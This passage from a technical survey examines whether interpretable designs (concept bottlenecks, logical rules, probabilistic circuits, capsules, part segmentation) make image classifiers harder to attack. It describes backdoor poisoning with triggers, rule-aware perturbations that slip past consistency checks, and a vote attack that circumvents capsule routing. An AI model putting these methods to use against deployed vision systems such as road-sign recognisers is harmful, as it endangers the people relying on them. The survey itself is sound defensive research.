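Small changes to the input are also a problem. Hoffmann and colleagues broke an early prototype network with a simple adversarial example in 2021, according to Baniecki and Biecek. Zhang and colleagues tested a newer one, PixPNet, with random changes to generated images of birds. Latent noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 changed 28.71% of its answers, compared with 23.99% for a ResNet, and PixPNet was also less stable in the other three settings. These results give no sign that prototypes make the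 network more stable, though they come from random noise rather than an attack.

### Why named concepts are harder to swap

Baniecki and Biecek think concept bottlenecks are safer against their kind of manipulation. A bottleneck has no step that replaces a concept with the nearest image part, so an attacker can't use that step to substitute a car. People label the concepts in the training data, so each detector can be checked against those labels. A backdoor would also be easier to notice if it made the model report a striped wing on a plain bird than if it highlighted a vaguely plausible patch of skin. These are arguments rather than test results, and the last one depends on someone comparing the reported concepts with the image.

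They also wrote that nobody had yet tried a backdoor on a concept bottleneck, but Sinha and Zhang describe one from 2024 by Lai and colleagues. Its trigger is a particular combination of concepts. Substituting that combination into the list of concepts makes the model predict a class the attacker has chosen. Lai and colleagues later proposed a defence in which several simpler classifiers vote on the answer.

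## Do logical rules over detected concepts help?

A concept bottleneck uses learned weights to turn its concept scores into a label, and the label can contradict the concepts. Some researchers replace or supplement those weights with logical rules. Several detectors analyze an image, and a reasoning step checks their outputs against rules such as "a stop sign is octagonal". If one network classifies the object as a stop sign and a shape detector finds a rectangle, at least one of them is wrong, and the system can reject the image or correct the answer.

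To fool a system that applies logical rules to detected concepts, an attacker needs a consistent set of wrong detector outputs, not just one. How much harder that is depends mostly on whether the detectors fail together.

### Three detectors and one perturbation

Suppose that three detectors vote and that an attack fools each of them on 30% of images. If they fail independently, the chance that at least two fail on the same image is

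$$3 \times 0.3^2 \times 0.7 + 0.3^3 = 0.216$$

If three detectors each fail independently on 30% of images, the majority is wrong on 21.6% of images, and with five detectors on 16.3%. But if any perturbation that fools one detector fools them all, the majority is wrong on 30% of images however many detectors vote. Voting can even raise the error rate. If three detectors always fail in pairs, and each of the three possible pairs fails on a different 15% of images, each detector still fails on 30% of images, but the majority is wrong on 45%.

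The detectors usually process the same image, so an attacker can look for one perturbation that raises all their losses at once. Their failures are therefore less likely to be independent than those of detectors with separate sensors that break at random. Fooling several detectors is still harder than fooling one, because a change that misleads the shape detector may do little to the colour detector, and both changes have to fit within one perturbation budget.

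### A second opinion on road signs

Gürel, Qi and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Enhanced Machine Learning Pipeline against Diverse Adversarial Attacks*, built a system of this kind for 12 types of German road sign. A main network names the sign, and weaker auxiliary models detect shapes and contents. For a yes-or-no question such as "is this a stop sign?", the system gives each possible answer $o$ (1 for yes, 0 for no) a probability:

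$$P(o) \propto \exp\Big(b_o + w_*\,\mathbb{1}[o=s_*] + \sum_i w_i\,\mathbb{1}[s_i\Rightarrow o] + \sum_j w_j\,\mathbb{1}[o\Rightarrow s_j]\Big)$$

Here $s_*$ is the main network's answer, each $s_i$ is a fact sufficient for a stop sign, and each $s_j$ is a fact necessary for one. The symbol $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. An implication is false only when its left side is true and its right side is false. The system learns the weights $w$ and the offsets $b_o$ from labelled examples.

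Suppose the offsets are equal and an attacker makes the main network mistake a speed-limit sign for a stop sign, but the octagon detector finds no octagon. The answer "yes" scores $w_*$ for agreeing with the main network, while "no" scores $w_j$ for satisfying the octagon rule. The system therefore corrects the mistake if $w_j$ is larger than $w_*$.

The octagon rule doesn't help when the attacker hides a real stop sign from the main network. The octagon is still there, so both "stop sign" and "not a stop sign" satisfy the rule. To catch this mistake, the system needs a fact that is sufficient to identify a stop sign, such as the word "STOP" read by a detector. A set of rules can therefore protect against some mistakes but not others.

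Gürel and colleagues proved that auxiliary models can make the system very accurate. In the simplest case, the main network is right on every clean image and wrong on every attacked one. There are $n$ auxiliary models of each kind. Each reports correctly at a rate $\alpha$ in the cases its rule covers and raises a false report at a rate $\epsilon$ in the others. The accuracy, averaged over clean and attacked images, is then at least

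$$1-\exp\big(-2n(\alpha-\epsilon)^2\big)$$

With $\alpha=0.8$, $\epsilon=0.3$ and ten models of each kind, that is 99.3%. But the proof assumes that the models' errors are independent once the true label is known, and this version also assumes that $\alpha$ and $\epsilon$ are the same with and without an attack. An attacker would try to violate both assumptions.

The experiments showed large gains. These are the accuracies under attacks with a max-norm budget:

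| Budget | Main network alone | With auxiliary models and rules |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 99.38% | 98.28% |
| 4/255 | 67.31% | 85.39% |
| 8/255 | 43.13% | 71.76% |
| 16/255 | 13.50% | 48.89% |
| 32/255 | 3.63% | 26.13% |

The rules raised accuracy from 5% to 87.5% against physical attacks on stop signs. All the accuracies in that test are multiples of 2.5%, which suggests it used only about 40 images.

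However, the attacks with full access targeted only the main network, so the table measures how badly perturbations designed for that network transfer to the auxiliary models. Gürel and colleagues also attacked copies trained to imitate the whole system, but that is weaker than following the gradient through the main network and every detector together. The system's true robustness is therefore probably well below the 71.76%.

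### Rejecting impossible descriptions

Rules can also serve as an alarm. Melacci, Ciravegna and colleagues (2020), in *Can Domain Knowledge Alleviate Adversarial Attacks in Multi-Label Classifiers?*, worked with networks that give each image several labels, such as "cat" and "animal". They turned each rule into a number that measures how badly the network's scores violate it. For "every cat is an animal", the violation is

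$$f_{\text{cat}}\,(1-f_{\text{animal}})$$

where each $f$ is a score between 0 and 1. With a cat score of 0.9 and an animal score of 0.2, the violation is 0.72. If the animal score is 0.95, the violation is only 0.045. The researchers added up the violations of all the rules and rejected an image if the total passed a threshold, which they set so that it would reject about 10% of ordinary validation images.

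An attacker can satisfy an "if … then" rule by making its first half false. For example, an image with no cat score can't violate a rule that begins "if cat". Melacci and colleagues therefore also required every image to have at least one main label, and gave more weight to rules that force some label to be active.

The first tests used attacks made on a substitute network by an attacker who didn't know about the rules. Rejecting images whose labels broke a rule improved the results considerably on a set of animal photographs, where the rules connected species with properties such as flying and laying eggs. It helped less on CIFAR-100, where the rules only placed each class in a broader group. Attacked images there often got both a wrong class and the matching wrong group, which broke no rule.

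An attacker who knows the rules can add the total rule violation to the loss and minimise both. In one example, this attack made the network classify an albatross as an ostrich. The violation rose at first, then fell below the threshold while the classification stayed wrong, so the system accepted the image. The attack that ignored the rules caused the same error, but its violation stayed high and the system caught it. In general, attacks that used the rules did far more damage, although on the animal photographs they needed larger perturbations against networks trained with the rules than against networks trained without them.

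Melacci and colleagues argue that attackers often won't know the rules. Secrecy is weak protection here, because anyone can guess a rule such as "cats are animals", and the defender can't replace it if it leaks.

LogicDef applies rules to whole scenes. It describes a picture as a scene graph, which lists the objects and the relations between them, and checks an object's label against its surroundings. Adversarial patches cover part of the picture with an arbitrary pattern. Such rules are more likely to work against a patch than against a perturbation spread over every pixel, because a patch may leave the neighbouring objects unchanged. But an attacker could design the patch to mislead the network that extracts the scene graph.

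### Neural probabilistic circuits

The systems discussed so far use rules to check a network's answer. A neural probabilistic circuit instead computes its answer entirely from the detected attributes, as a concept bottleneck does. *Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Neural Probabilistic Circuits* (Chen and Zhao, 2025) analyses this design and proposes a more robust version.

One part of the system, the attribute recogniser, is a set of neural networks. For a road sign, they output probabilities for each colour, shape, symbol and text. The other part is a probabilistic circuit, a network of sums and products that stores how often each combination of attributes occurs with each class. It can compute exactly, for example, how likely a no-entry sign is given "red, circle, slash". To get the probability of class $y$ for an image $x$, the system considers every combination $a=(a_1,\dots,a_K)$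 of the $K$ attributes:

$$P(y\mid x)=\sum_{a}\;\Big(\prod_{k=1}^{K}P(a_k\mid x)\Big)\;P(y\mid a)$$

The product is the probability that the image has this combination, and $P(y\mid a)$ comes from the circuit. An attacker who changes the image can change only the product, because the circuit never receives the image.

Chen and Zhao used this to bound how much an attack can change the answer. Their measure is total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute changes in all the probabilities. It is 0 if nothing changes and 1 if the old and new distributions have no overlap. Writing $d$ for this distance and $\tilde{x}$ for the attacked image,

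$$d\big(P(Y\mid x),\,P(Y\mid\tilde x)\big)\;\le\;\sum_{k=1}^{K} d\big(P(A_k\mid x),\,P(A_k\mid\tilde x)\big)$$

If an attack shifts only the colour probabilities, by 0.2, and the shape probabilities, by 0.1, it can shift the class probabilities by at most 0.3. The circuit takes averages weighted by the attribute probabilities, which can't enlarge the total change. A linear second stage has no such limit, since large weights can magnify small changes in the concepts.

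Chen and Zhao describe the circuit as "free for robustness", in the sense that it adds no weakness of its own. All the robustness has to come from the attribute recogniser, which is an ordinary neural network. If the attacker can fully reverse one attribute, the bound reaches 1 and guarantees nothing. The argument also works for any fixed table of class probabilities given the attributes, so it isn't specific to circuits.

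### Correcting attributes like a damaged message

The robust version keeps both trained parts and changes only how it combines them. It works like an error-correcting code, where valid messages differ in so many places that a receiver can repair a few wrong symbols:

1. List the attribute combinations that are common in the data, and group them by class. Call the group for class $y$ $V_y$.
2. Find the smallest number of attributes, $d_{\min}$, in which combinations from two different classes differ.
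3. Compute the radius $r=\lfloor (d_{\min}-1)/2\rfloor$, the number of wrong attributes that the system can repair.
4. Give each class a neighbourhood $\mathcal{N}(y,r)$, which contains its own combinations and all the uncommon ones that differ from them in at most $r$ attributes.
5. Score the classes by the total probability of each neighbourhood:

$$\Phi(y\mid x)=\sum_{y'}P\big(a\in\mathcal{N}(y',r)\mid x\big)\sum_{a\in V_{y'}}P(y\mid a)$$

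The scores are then rescaled to add up to 1.

In one of Chen and Zhao's tests, the system must add three handwritten digits. The data contain only ten triples, any two of which differ in all three positions, so the radius is 1. One triple is (6, 3, 7), which sums to 16. Suppose an attack makes the recogniser 90% sure that the 6 is a 5. The original method gives most of the weight to (5, 3, 7), which isn't one of the ten triples, so the circuit has little basis for choosing a class. The robust method treats (5, 3, 7) as a corrupted version of (6, 3, 7) and still answers 16.

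If the attacker changes two digits and the recogniser outputs (9, 6, 7), the nearest listed triple is (9, 6, 8), so the system answers 23. The repair also works only if the other 990 triples never occur. Given an unaltered picture of 5, 3 and 7, the system would answer 16 instead of 15.

All the methods compared reached at least 98.5% accuracy on clean images. In a version with five digits and a radius of 2, PGD attacked one digit at a time with a budget of 0.11 of the brightness range. Accuracy fell below 40% for the original method but stayed above 80% for the robust one. The robust method's advantage tended to shrink when the attacker targeted more digits than the radius allows for. On synthetic faces with eight attributes, the two methods performed almost equally well.

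Chen and Zhao also tried different radii on the five-digit task. At a radius of 5, every neighbourhood contains every combination, so the image no longer affects the answer. The attack therefore had no effect, but the system was right on only 29.9% of images with or without it.

Road signs were harder. In the full German dataset, some classes differ in only one attribute, so the radius is 0 and no repair is possible. Chen and Zhao merged the signs into four broad classes to raise the radius to 1, but the advantage over ordinary concept bottlenecks still faded as the attack budget grew. An attack on one attribute also changed the others, probably because the recogniser had learned shortcuts. For instance, diamond-shaped signs in these data are always white, so a network can predict the colour from the shape. One perturbation then causes several errors, as in the example of three detectors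 that fail together.

Adversarial training of the recogniser reduced this spread and made both methods more robust. Chen and Zhao also suggest increasing the radius by listing an attribute twice. This increases the nominal distance between classes, but an attack that changes the attribute would probably change both copies.

These tests attacked the attributes rather than the final answer. A better-informed attacker would pick a wrong class and push the image close to that class by changing whichever attributes are easiest to change. The figures show that the system can repair scattered errors, but no one has yet run the attack that would test whether it can resist an attacker who chooses which errors to cause.

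### Training a network through the rules

Other systems make the reasoning step differentiable, so that the detectors can learn from the final labels alone. In *On the Promise for Assurance of Differentiable Neurosymbolic Reasoning Paradigms*, Richards, Yaros and colleagues (2025) tested this approach with Scallop, a programming language for logical rules that passes gradients back to a network. On each task, they compared the Scallop system with a plain network that had the same image or sound encoder but learned the reasoning step too. The attacker had full access to both systems, including the rules.

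The table gives clean accuracy and the share of it lost to the attack. All the Scallop results come from versions that use the three most likely derivations of each answer.

| Task | Plain network, clean | Plain network, share lost | With rules, clean | With rules, share lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of two digits | 98.4% | 8.0% | 98.6% | 4.5% |
| Sum of five digits | 28.3% | 99.1% | 96.3% | 10.4% |
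| Count of 3s and 4s among five digits | 97.5% | 31.4% | 98.1% | 9.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 77.2% | 97.2% | 71.3% | 94.3% |
| Leaf species | 86.3% | 60.0% | 81.8% | 70.5% |
| Connected dots (Pathfinder) | 72.6% | 71.3% | 73.4% | 99.0% |
| Spoken words | 86.2% | 66.4% | 84.8% | 86.9% |

The plain network had barely learned five-digit sums, so the impressive result in that row is less meaningful. Counting 3s and 4s is a fairer comparison because both systems did it well before the attack. Afterwards, the plain network had about 67% accuracy and the one with rules about 89%. The exact operation was known in advance, so the program could replace a learned layer that an attacker could exploit. The attack budget was only 0.03, a tenth of what studies of handwritten digits commonly allow, so most of the digit detectors probably still worked.

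On CIFAR-10, the rules described classes by concepts such as "is transportation" and "has wheels". The attack reduced both systems' accuracy to less than 5%. On leaves and speech, the rules made the loss of accuracy larger.

A system that learns its concepts from final labels alone can learn the wrong ones, as happened on Pathfinder. The rules were supposed to work with dots and the connections between them, but when Richards and colleagues plotted the detectors' outputs, they found that these hardly tracked the real dots and lines. The network had learned to switch a single "dot" on or off in the same part of every image, which was enough for the rules to produce the answer. Because of this reasoning shortcut, an attacker only had to flip that one signal. People could see the shortcut because the system had named intermediate facts, but the rules did not prevent it.

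### Backdoors and reachable answers

Corallo, Conti and colleagues (2026), in *Does Reasoning Mitigate Backdoor Attacks?*, give the clearest account of what rules can block. They studied backdoors that an attacker plants by adding a trigger and a false label to some of the training images. They tested DeepProbLog, which combines neural detectors with a logic program. The attacker altered 10% of the training examples but couldn't change the program.

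In one task, the system gets a picture of a digit $z$ and a separate, trusted number $c$ from 0 to 9, and has to output their product. The attacker can change how the system reads the picture but not the value of $c$. Corallo and colleagues define the reachability of a target answer $y_t$ as

$$\mathcal{R}(y_t)=\max_{z}\;\Pr_{c}\big[\mathcal{K}(z,c)=y_t\big]$$

where $\mathcal{K}(z,c)$ is the answer that the program derives. In words, the attacker picks the one false reading that leads to the target for as many values of $c$ as possible.

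The encoder never receives $c$, so it can't vary the false reading with $c$. If the target is 0, the trigger can make every digit look like a 0, and the product is always 0, so reachability is 1. If the target is 24, reading the digit as a 3 works only when $c$ is 8, and no other reading works for more than one value of $c$, so reachability is about 0.1. No two digits multiply to 13, so its reachability is 0.

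The measure predicted the results well. Success rates here are averages over four kinds of trigger, one of which failed on the arithmetic tasks even against plain networks:

| Task | Attacker's target | Reachability | Average success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplication | 0 | 1.00 | 76.6% |
| Multiplication | 24 | 0.10 | 7.3% |
| Multiplication | 13 | 0 | 0% |
| Matching clothes | Bag | 0.81 | 74.6% |
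| Matching clothes | T-shirt | 0.61 | 50.8% |
| Driving | Forward | 1.00 | 68.4% |
| Driving | Forward and stop | 0 | 0% |

In the clothing task, the system identifies a pictured item that has to suit a second, known item. A bag suits nearly everything, so the rules rarely exclude it. In the driving task, the rules always blocked the impossible command to go forward and stop at the same time, which the triggers induced in plain networks between 42% and 99.7% of the time. But the rules allow "forward", the command an attacker who wants a crash would choose. When the trigger was a simple patch and the target was "forward", the attack succeeded 97.3% of the time with rules and 97.9% without.

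The rules didn't stop the encoder from learning the trigger. Images with the trigger formed their own cluster in the embedding space even when only 1% of the training data contained it, and the cluster appeared earlier than in the plain network. The program only prevented some of the wrong answers that the false reading would have produced.

The rules mostly stopped protecting the model when the attacker would accept any wrong answer. Corallo and colleagues trained triggers to turn each answer into the next one. For sums, a patch trigger succeeded 92.6% of the time with rules and 98.4% without, while a trigger that slightly warps the image succeeded more often with rules (86.4% against 55.6%). Reading a digit as one higher raises the sum by one, so the false answers obey the rules of arithmetic. No such shift works for products, where the warping trigger succeeded only 0.6% of the time with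 rules and 83.3% without.

Reachability also helps explain the results on perturbed images, although Corallo and colleagues defined it for backdoors. When every fact comes from the attacked image, as with a road sign in front of a single camera, the attacker can aim for a consistent description of any real type of sign. The rules restrict the attacker more if some facts come from a source the attacker can't alter, such as a map of the signs along the road. Corallo and colleagues propose adding such trusted context but have not yet tested how much it would improve robustness.

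## Does describing objects by their parts and poses help?

Rules over detected attributes usually check which attributes are present, not how they fit together. A picture of a face with its eyes, nose and mouth shuffled has all the right parts, and ordinary networks often still label it a face. De Sousa Ribeiro, Duarte and colleagues (2022) call this the "Picasso problem" in *Learning with Capsules*. Some researchers therefore build networks that also represent each part's position and orientation. To fool such a network, an attacker would have to produce a false but consistent arrangement of parts, which should be harder than altering a texture.

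### Parts that vote for a whole

Most image classifiers are convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters at every position in the picture. Capsule networks, in the form that Sabour, Frosst and Hinton introduced in 2017, add groups of units called capsules. Each capsule outputs a vector whose length gives the probability that a part or object is present, and whose direction describes its pose (position, angle and size) and other properties. If the object turns, the direction should change while the length stays about the same.

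The network combines parts into objects through routing by agreement:

1. A convolutional encoder computes a vector $u_i$ for each part capsule.
2. Each part votes on the pose of every possible object $j$. The vote is $\hat u_{j|i}=W_{ij}u_i$, where the learned matrix $W_{ij}$ relates the part's pose to the object's, as the position of a nose suggests the position of the face.
3. The network adds up the votes for each object, using weights $c_{ij}$ that start out equal, and squashes the sum to a length below 1:

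$$s_j=\sum_i c_{ij}\,\hat u_{j|i}, \qquad v_j=\frac{\|s_j\|^2}{1+\|s_j\|^2}\,\frac{s_j}{\|s_j\|}$$

4. It gives more weight to votes that point the same way as the result $v_j$, then repeats step 3, typically for three rounds in all.

Suppose two parts vote on "face" and "house". Both vote (2, 0) for the face. For the house, one votes (2, 0) and the other votes (−2, 0). With equal weights of 0.5, the face votes add up to a vector of length 2, which the network squashes to 0.8, and the house votes cancel out. The update then raises each part's weight for the face from 0.5 to about 0.83, and the face capsule's length rises to about 0.92.

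In a high-dimensional space, votes rarely agree by accident, so agreement is good evidence that the object is there. De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues add that capsules are meant to learn features closer to those people perceive, which should make adversarial examples less effective. But an attacker can try to make votes agree on purpose. The part vectors come from an ordinary convolutional encoder, and if it amplifies small changes, an attacker can alter many votes at once. Routing may then help the attacker, because it gives more weight to votes that agree, even if they are false.

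### Early claims and harder attacks

Hinton and colleagues in 2018 and Hahn and colleagues in 2019 reported that capsule networks withstood attacks better than comparable convolutional networks. Michels, Uelwer and colleagues (2019), in *On the Vulnerability of Capsule Networks to Adversarial Attacks*, tested this with pairs of networks that had almost the same clean accuracy, such as 88.22% and 88.21% on CIFAR-10. They measured the average Euclidean size of the changes that four attacks needed:

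| Attack | MNIST, convolutional | MNIST, capsules | CIFAR-10, convolutional | CIFAR-10, capsules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini-Wagner (aims for a chosen wrong class) | 1.40 | 1.82 | 0.37 | 0.23 |
| Boundary attack (uses only the predicted label) | 3.07 | 3.26 | 1.38 | 0.72 |
| DeepFool (steps to the nearest boundary) | 1.07 | 2.02 | 0.23 | 0.16 |
| Universal (one change for many images) | 6.71 | 11.45 | 2.45 | 2.70 |

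On handwritten digits, attacks needed larger changes to the images to fool capsule networks than to fool convolutional ones, but on CIFAR-10 three of the four attacks needed smaller changes. Results on pictures of clothes and house numbers were also mixed. Michels and colleagues concluded that sufficiently sophisticated attacks can fool capsule networks as easily as convolutional ones.

Their figures also suggest that DeepFool overstates how robust capsule networks are. The Carlini-Wagner attack aims for a particular wrong class, so it should need changes at least as large as DeepFool, which accepts any wrong class. It needed larger changes than DeepFool on all four test sets for the convolutional networks, but smaller ones on three of the four for the capsule networks. DeepFool therefore probably missed smaller changes that would have fooled the capsule networks.

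Routing is a likely reason for such misses, since it is a loop that can mask the gradient. Gu, Wu and Tresp (2021), in *Effective and Efficient Vote Attack on Capsule Networks*, designed an attack that avoids it. The attack averages the votes of all $N$ part capsules for each class and computes the loss from these scores, where $g$ is the squashing function:

$$Z_j(x+\delta)=\log\Big\|\,g\Big(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\hat u_{j|i}(x+\delta)\Big)\Big\|$$

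PGD then looks for the perturbation that raises this loss the most, and the complete network, routing included, classifies the result. Gu and colleagues compared a ResNet-18 with a capsule network that used the same ResNet-18 to compute its part capsules. These are the accuracies on CIFAR-10 under PGD at a budget of 0.031, or about 8/255:

| Training | ResNet-18 | Capsules, ordinary attack | Capsules, vote attack |
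|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0% | 17.3% | 4.83% |
| Adversarial | 43.91% | 45.49% | 43.65% |
| Adversarial, using both attacks | – | 49.62% | 44.12% |

Most of the capsule network's advantage disappeared under the vote attack. The remaining 4.83% may be too high, because the attack skips routing in the forward pass as well as in the gradient computation, a shortcut that made BPDA much less effective. Gu and colleagues expected stronger attacks to lower the figure, and they declined to call capsules more robust. They noted that their capsule network had more parameters than the ResNet-18.

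After adversarial training, the two designs were about equally robust, but the capsule networks had lower clean accuracy (75.0% and 76.42%, compared with 79.45%). On house numbers, the adversarially trained capsule networks were slightly less robust than the ResNet-18.

Capsule networks usually include a decoder that redraws the image from the winning class's capsule, and Qin and colleagues used it in 2020 to detect attacks. Their system raises an alarm if the redrawn image differs too much from the input, with a threshold that rejects 5% of ordinary images. On pictures of clothes, a vote attack that was not designed to avoid the alarm changed 94.7% of answers, and 55.3% of all attacks both succeeded and went undetected. When the attack also reduced the difference between the redrawn image and the input, that share rose to 86.1%. Some of the undetected images had visibly changed, and a few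 looked like the class the attacker was aiming for, so the decoder may make some attacks harder to hide from a person.

### Do routing and poses help with rotated digits?

Capsules were meant to handle changes of viewpoint, so they might still be worth using for that. In *Capsule Network is Not More Robust than Convolutional Network*, Gu, Tresp and Hu (2021) tested this by removing or changing one component at a time. They studied affine changes (shifting, rotating, stretching and slanting the image), overlapping digits, and how compactly the network represents meaningful properties. Despite the broad title, they did not study adversarial attacks.

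They trained networks on digits placed at random positions, stopped each at about 99.2% accuracy, and tested it on digits that had also been rotated, stretched and slanted:

| Network | Accuracy on transformed digits |
|---|---|
| Convolutional network from the original comparison | 66% |
| Capsule network | 79% |
| Capsule network without routing | 81.81% |
| Capsule network without routing, with shared pose matrices | 93.21% |
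| Convolutional network with averaging over positions | 94.11% |

In the original design, parts at different positions have different matrices $W_{ij}$, so what the network learns about a nose in one corner doesn't carry over to another. Sharing the matrices helped far more than removing routing did. The simple network in the last row did slightly better still, with 5.3 million parameters to the original capsule network's 13.5 million. Capsules had looked good partly because the network they were first compared with was weak.

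Gu and colleagues attributed the success with overlapping digits mainly to the extra capacity of the pose matrices. Squashing and image reconstruction helped the network learn meaningful properties, but a convolutional network can use both techniques too.

### A contrary result

Marchisio, De Marco and colleagues (2023), in *RobCaps*, concluded that capsules do improve robustness on more complex images. They compared DeepCaps, a deeper capsule network, with a ResNet-20 and with a convolutional network of the same depth as DeepCaps. These are the accuracies under PGD:

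| Test set | Budget | DeepCaps | ResNet-20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.05 | 1.20% | 86.78% |
| German road signs | 0.02 | 50.35% | 18.99% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.005 | 37.49% | 1.41% |

The equally deep convolutional network also did worse than DeepCaps on road signs and CIFAR-10, so depth alone doesn't explain the advantage. But the perturbation budget on CIFAR-10 was only about 1.3/255, a sixth of the one in the vote attack experiments. The attacks that used DeepCaps's own gradient all computed it through routing. Marchisio and colleagues also avoided routing by copying perturbations from ResNet-20, but copied Carlini-Wagner perturbations rarely worked in either direction. On CIFAR-10, DeepCaps kept 89.2% accuracy on those from ResNet-20, and ResNet-20 kept 86.8% on those from DeepCaps. The Carlini-Wagner attack normally searches for the smallest successful change, but here it stopped after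 at most five steps on CIFAR-10 and ten on MNIST. Applied directly, it still fooled every network on every CIFAR-10 image, though it needed an average change of 0.34 for DeepCaps and only 0.12 for ResNet-20.

Routing doesn't seem to explain this advantage. When Marchisio and colleagues reduced routing to a single round, the average change on CIFAR-10 rose to 0.46. If routing had protected the network by masking its gradient, the attack should have become easier. However, the network still used squashing, which is nearly flat for long vectors and so could also hinder an attack. The attack's five steps are too few to tell whether it did.

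The ranking also varies between studies and attacks. Michels and colleagues found capsule networks harder to fool on MNIST and mostly easier on CIFAR-10, while DeepCaps showed the opposite pattern under the PGD attack. Under the Carlini-Wagner attack, DeepCaps was harder to fool than ResNet-20 on both datasets. The studies used different capsule designs and comparison networks, and these differences may matter more than whether a network has capsules. Marchisio and colleagues found that adversarial training made DeepCaps more robust, but they don't report training the convolutional networks the same way. In the comparison that used adversarial training for both kinds of network, capsules had almost no advantage.

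Capsules are also hard to test on large photographs. De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues describe a capsule model that needed about a quarter of the arithmetic of a convolutional one but was much slower and ran out of memory at much smaller sizes. Standard software and chips are poorly suited to a capsule model's voting and routing steps.

### Segmenting the parts first

To train a part-based model, people outline parts such as heads, wings and wheels in the training images, and a network learns to assign a part label to each point of a new picture. Li, Wang and colleagues (2022) built such a system, ROCK, in *Recognizing Object by Components with Human Prior Knowledge Enhances Adversarial Robustness*. They took the idea from a psychological theory that people recognise objects by dividing them into components.

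ROCK keeps the largest connected region for each part and checks which parts touch. A bird's torso, for example, should touch its head and legs. Each class $c$ then gets the score

$$S_c=\frac{\sum_r N_r\,m_r\,P_r}{\sum_r N_r}$$

Here $r$ runs over the links the class should have, and $m_r$ is 1 if the system finds the link and 0 otherwise. $P_r$ is the sum of the network's confidence in the two parts, and $N_r$ is the number of times the link occurs in the training images. If the training images contain 900 head-torso links and 100 wing-torso links, hiding the wing lowers the bird score only slightly.

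The value of $m_r$ jumps between 0 and 1, so PGD can't follow the gradient through the whole system. Li and colleagues designed five attacks that avoid this step. Four target the segmentation, pushing it away from the correct labels, towards another image's parts, towards empty background or towards random labels. The fifth ignores the check for links and lowers the rest of the score.

On a set of photographs with ten classes, ROCK kept 23.3% accuracy at 1/255 under a version of AutoAttack that used the most effective of these gradients, while an ordinary ResNet-50 kept 2.9%. At 2/255, ROCK kept 5.7% and the ResNet-50 kept 0.0%. Their clean accuracies were nearly equal, at 80.7% and 80.0% respectively.

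To find out where the gain came from, Li and colleagues tested simpler versions under 40 steps of PGD. The other dataset in this table has 125 classes:

| What the network predicts | Ten classes, 1/255 | 125 classes, 0.5/255 |
|---|---|---|
| One label for the whole image | 5.4% | 23.1% |
| An object label at each point | 14.4% | 24.9% |
| A part label at each point | 19.4% | 27.9% |
| Part labels, with a check for links | 27.5% | 30.9% |
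| The full system, with weighted links | 28.2% | 31.3% |

On the ten-class set, labelling every point gave the biggest single gain, without any information about parts. Adding parts gave another five percentage points, and adding the check for links gave eight more. That check is also the step that blocks the gradient, so its contribution is the least certain.

Attacks that use no gradient gave some evidence that masked gradients weren't inflating ROCK's accuracy. At 2/255 on the ten-class set, an attack that uses only the predicted label left ROCK with 46.1% accuracy, while the strongest of the five special attacks left 8.6%. When gradients are masked, the gradient-free attack often lowers accuracy more. But the label-only attack had only 5,000 steps per image, far fewer than such attacks can need. Li and colleagues also reported the lowest accuracy under any single one of their five attacks,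 and the share of images that survive all five may be lower.

ROCK kept a smaller advantage when combined with adversarial training. With the strongest training method, it reached 17.3% accuracy under the modified AutoAttack at 8/255 on the 125 classes, compared with 11.5% for a ResNet-50. With a larger network of another type, the figures were 20.4% and 14.2%. Under plain adversarial training, ROCK led the ResNet-50 by only 1.3 points.

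### Part labels for all of ImageNet

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), two of whom also worked on ROCK, criticize it more sharply in *PartImageNet++ Dataset*. They warn that ROCK's non-differentiable step may lead testers to overestimate its robustness, and say its inventors tested it only on small datasets with convenient parts. They also describe a related design by Sitawarin and colleagues that passes the segmented parts to a tiny neural classifier instead of a set of rules. That design reached 39.4% accuracy at 8/255, but only had to distinguish 11 broad categories.

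To test parts on all 1,000 ImageNet classes, Li and colleagues assembled outlines of the parts in 100 images per class. They reused outlines from an earlier dataset for 90 classes. Fifty annotators spent about 8,000 hours drawing new ones for the other 910. A segmentation network trained on these outlines then labelled the parts in the remaining training images.

Their own model uses the parts only during training. It is a ResNet-50 with small extra layers that predict the parts from its intermediate features, and it minimises

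$$L=L_{\text{cls}}+\lambda L_{\text{seg}}$$

where $L_{\text{cls}}$ measures errors in the class, $L_{\text{seg}}$ measures errors in the parts, and $\lambda$ was 1. After adversarial training, the researchers removed the extra layers. What remained was an ordinary classifier with no rules or jumps, so AutoAttack could test it in the usual way.

| Model, adversarially trained on ImageNet | Clean | 4/255 | 8/255 |
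|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 67.1% | 38.1% | 12.6% |
| ResNet-50 with part labels in training | 67.8% | 39.1% | 13.6% |
| Two-stage model that classifies from the parts | 67.3% | 38.7% | 13.0% |

The gain at 4/255 is one point. With 10,000 test images, each accuracy has a sampling error of about one point either way, but all the networks were tested on the same images. The part-trained network also did better under two other kinds of attack, including a Euclidean one with a budget of 2 (24.3% against 21.6%). A small real improvement is therefore plausible, but less certain than it appears from the table, because three other arrangements of the extra layers gave only 36.9% to 37.1% at 4/255, which is worse than using no parts. If the researchers chose the best arrangement by its test score, some of the gain may be luck.

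Making the class depend on the detected parts gave no further benefit. The two-stage model had more than twice as many parameters as the part-trained ResNet-50 and did slightly worse. When part labels help, they seem to do so by giving the encoder more to learn from. They also need to be plentiful. Training with only the hand-outlined images gave 33.0% at 4/255, about five points below the network without parts.

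### Objects as slots

Outlining parts by hand takes a lot of work, so other researchers train networks to separate a scene into objects without labels. These networks have a small number of vectors called slots. For each region of the image, the network divides attention weights among the slots, then updates each slot using mainly the regions that gave it the most weight. After a few rounds, each slot should represent one object, and a decoder rebuilds the image or its features from the slots.

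Slots don't automatically tolerate even natural damage to an image, though they might ignore accidental textures and backgrounds. In *RobustCLEVR*, Drenkow and Unberath (2023) tested six object-centric methods, some of which separate objects in other ways, on computer-generated scenes with effects such as blur, clouds and glare. They measured how well each method's object regions overlapped the true ones. For one method, the overlap fell from 73.0% to 25.2% when the image's brightness curve changed, though random noise hardly affected it. Even training on the same kinds of damage didn't guarantee robustness.

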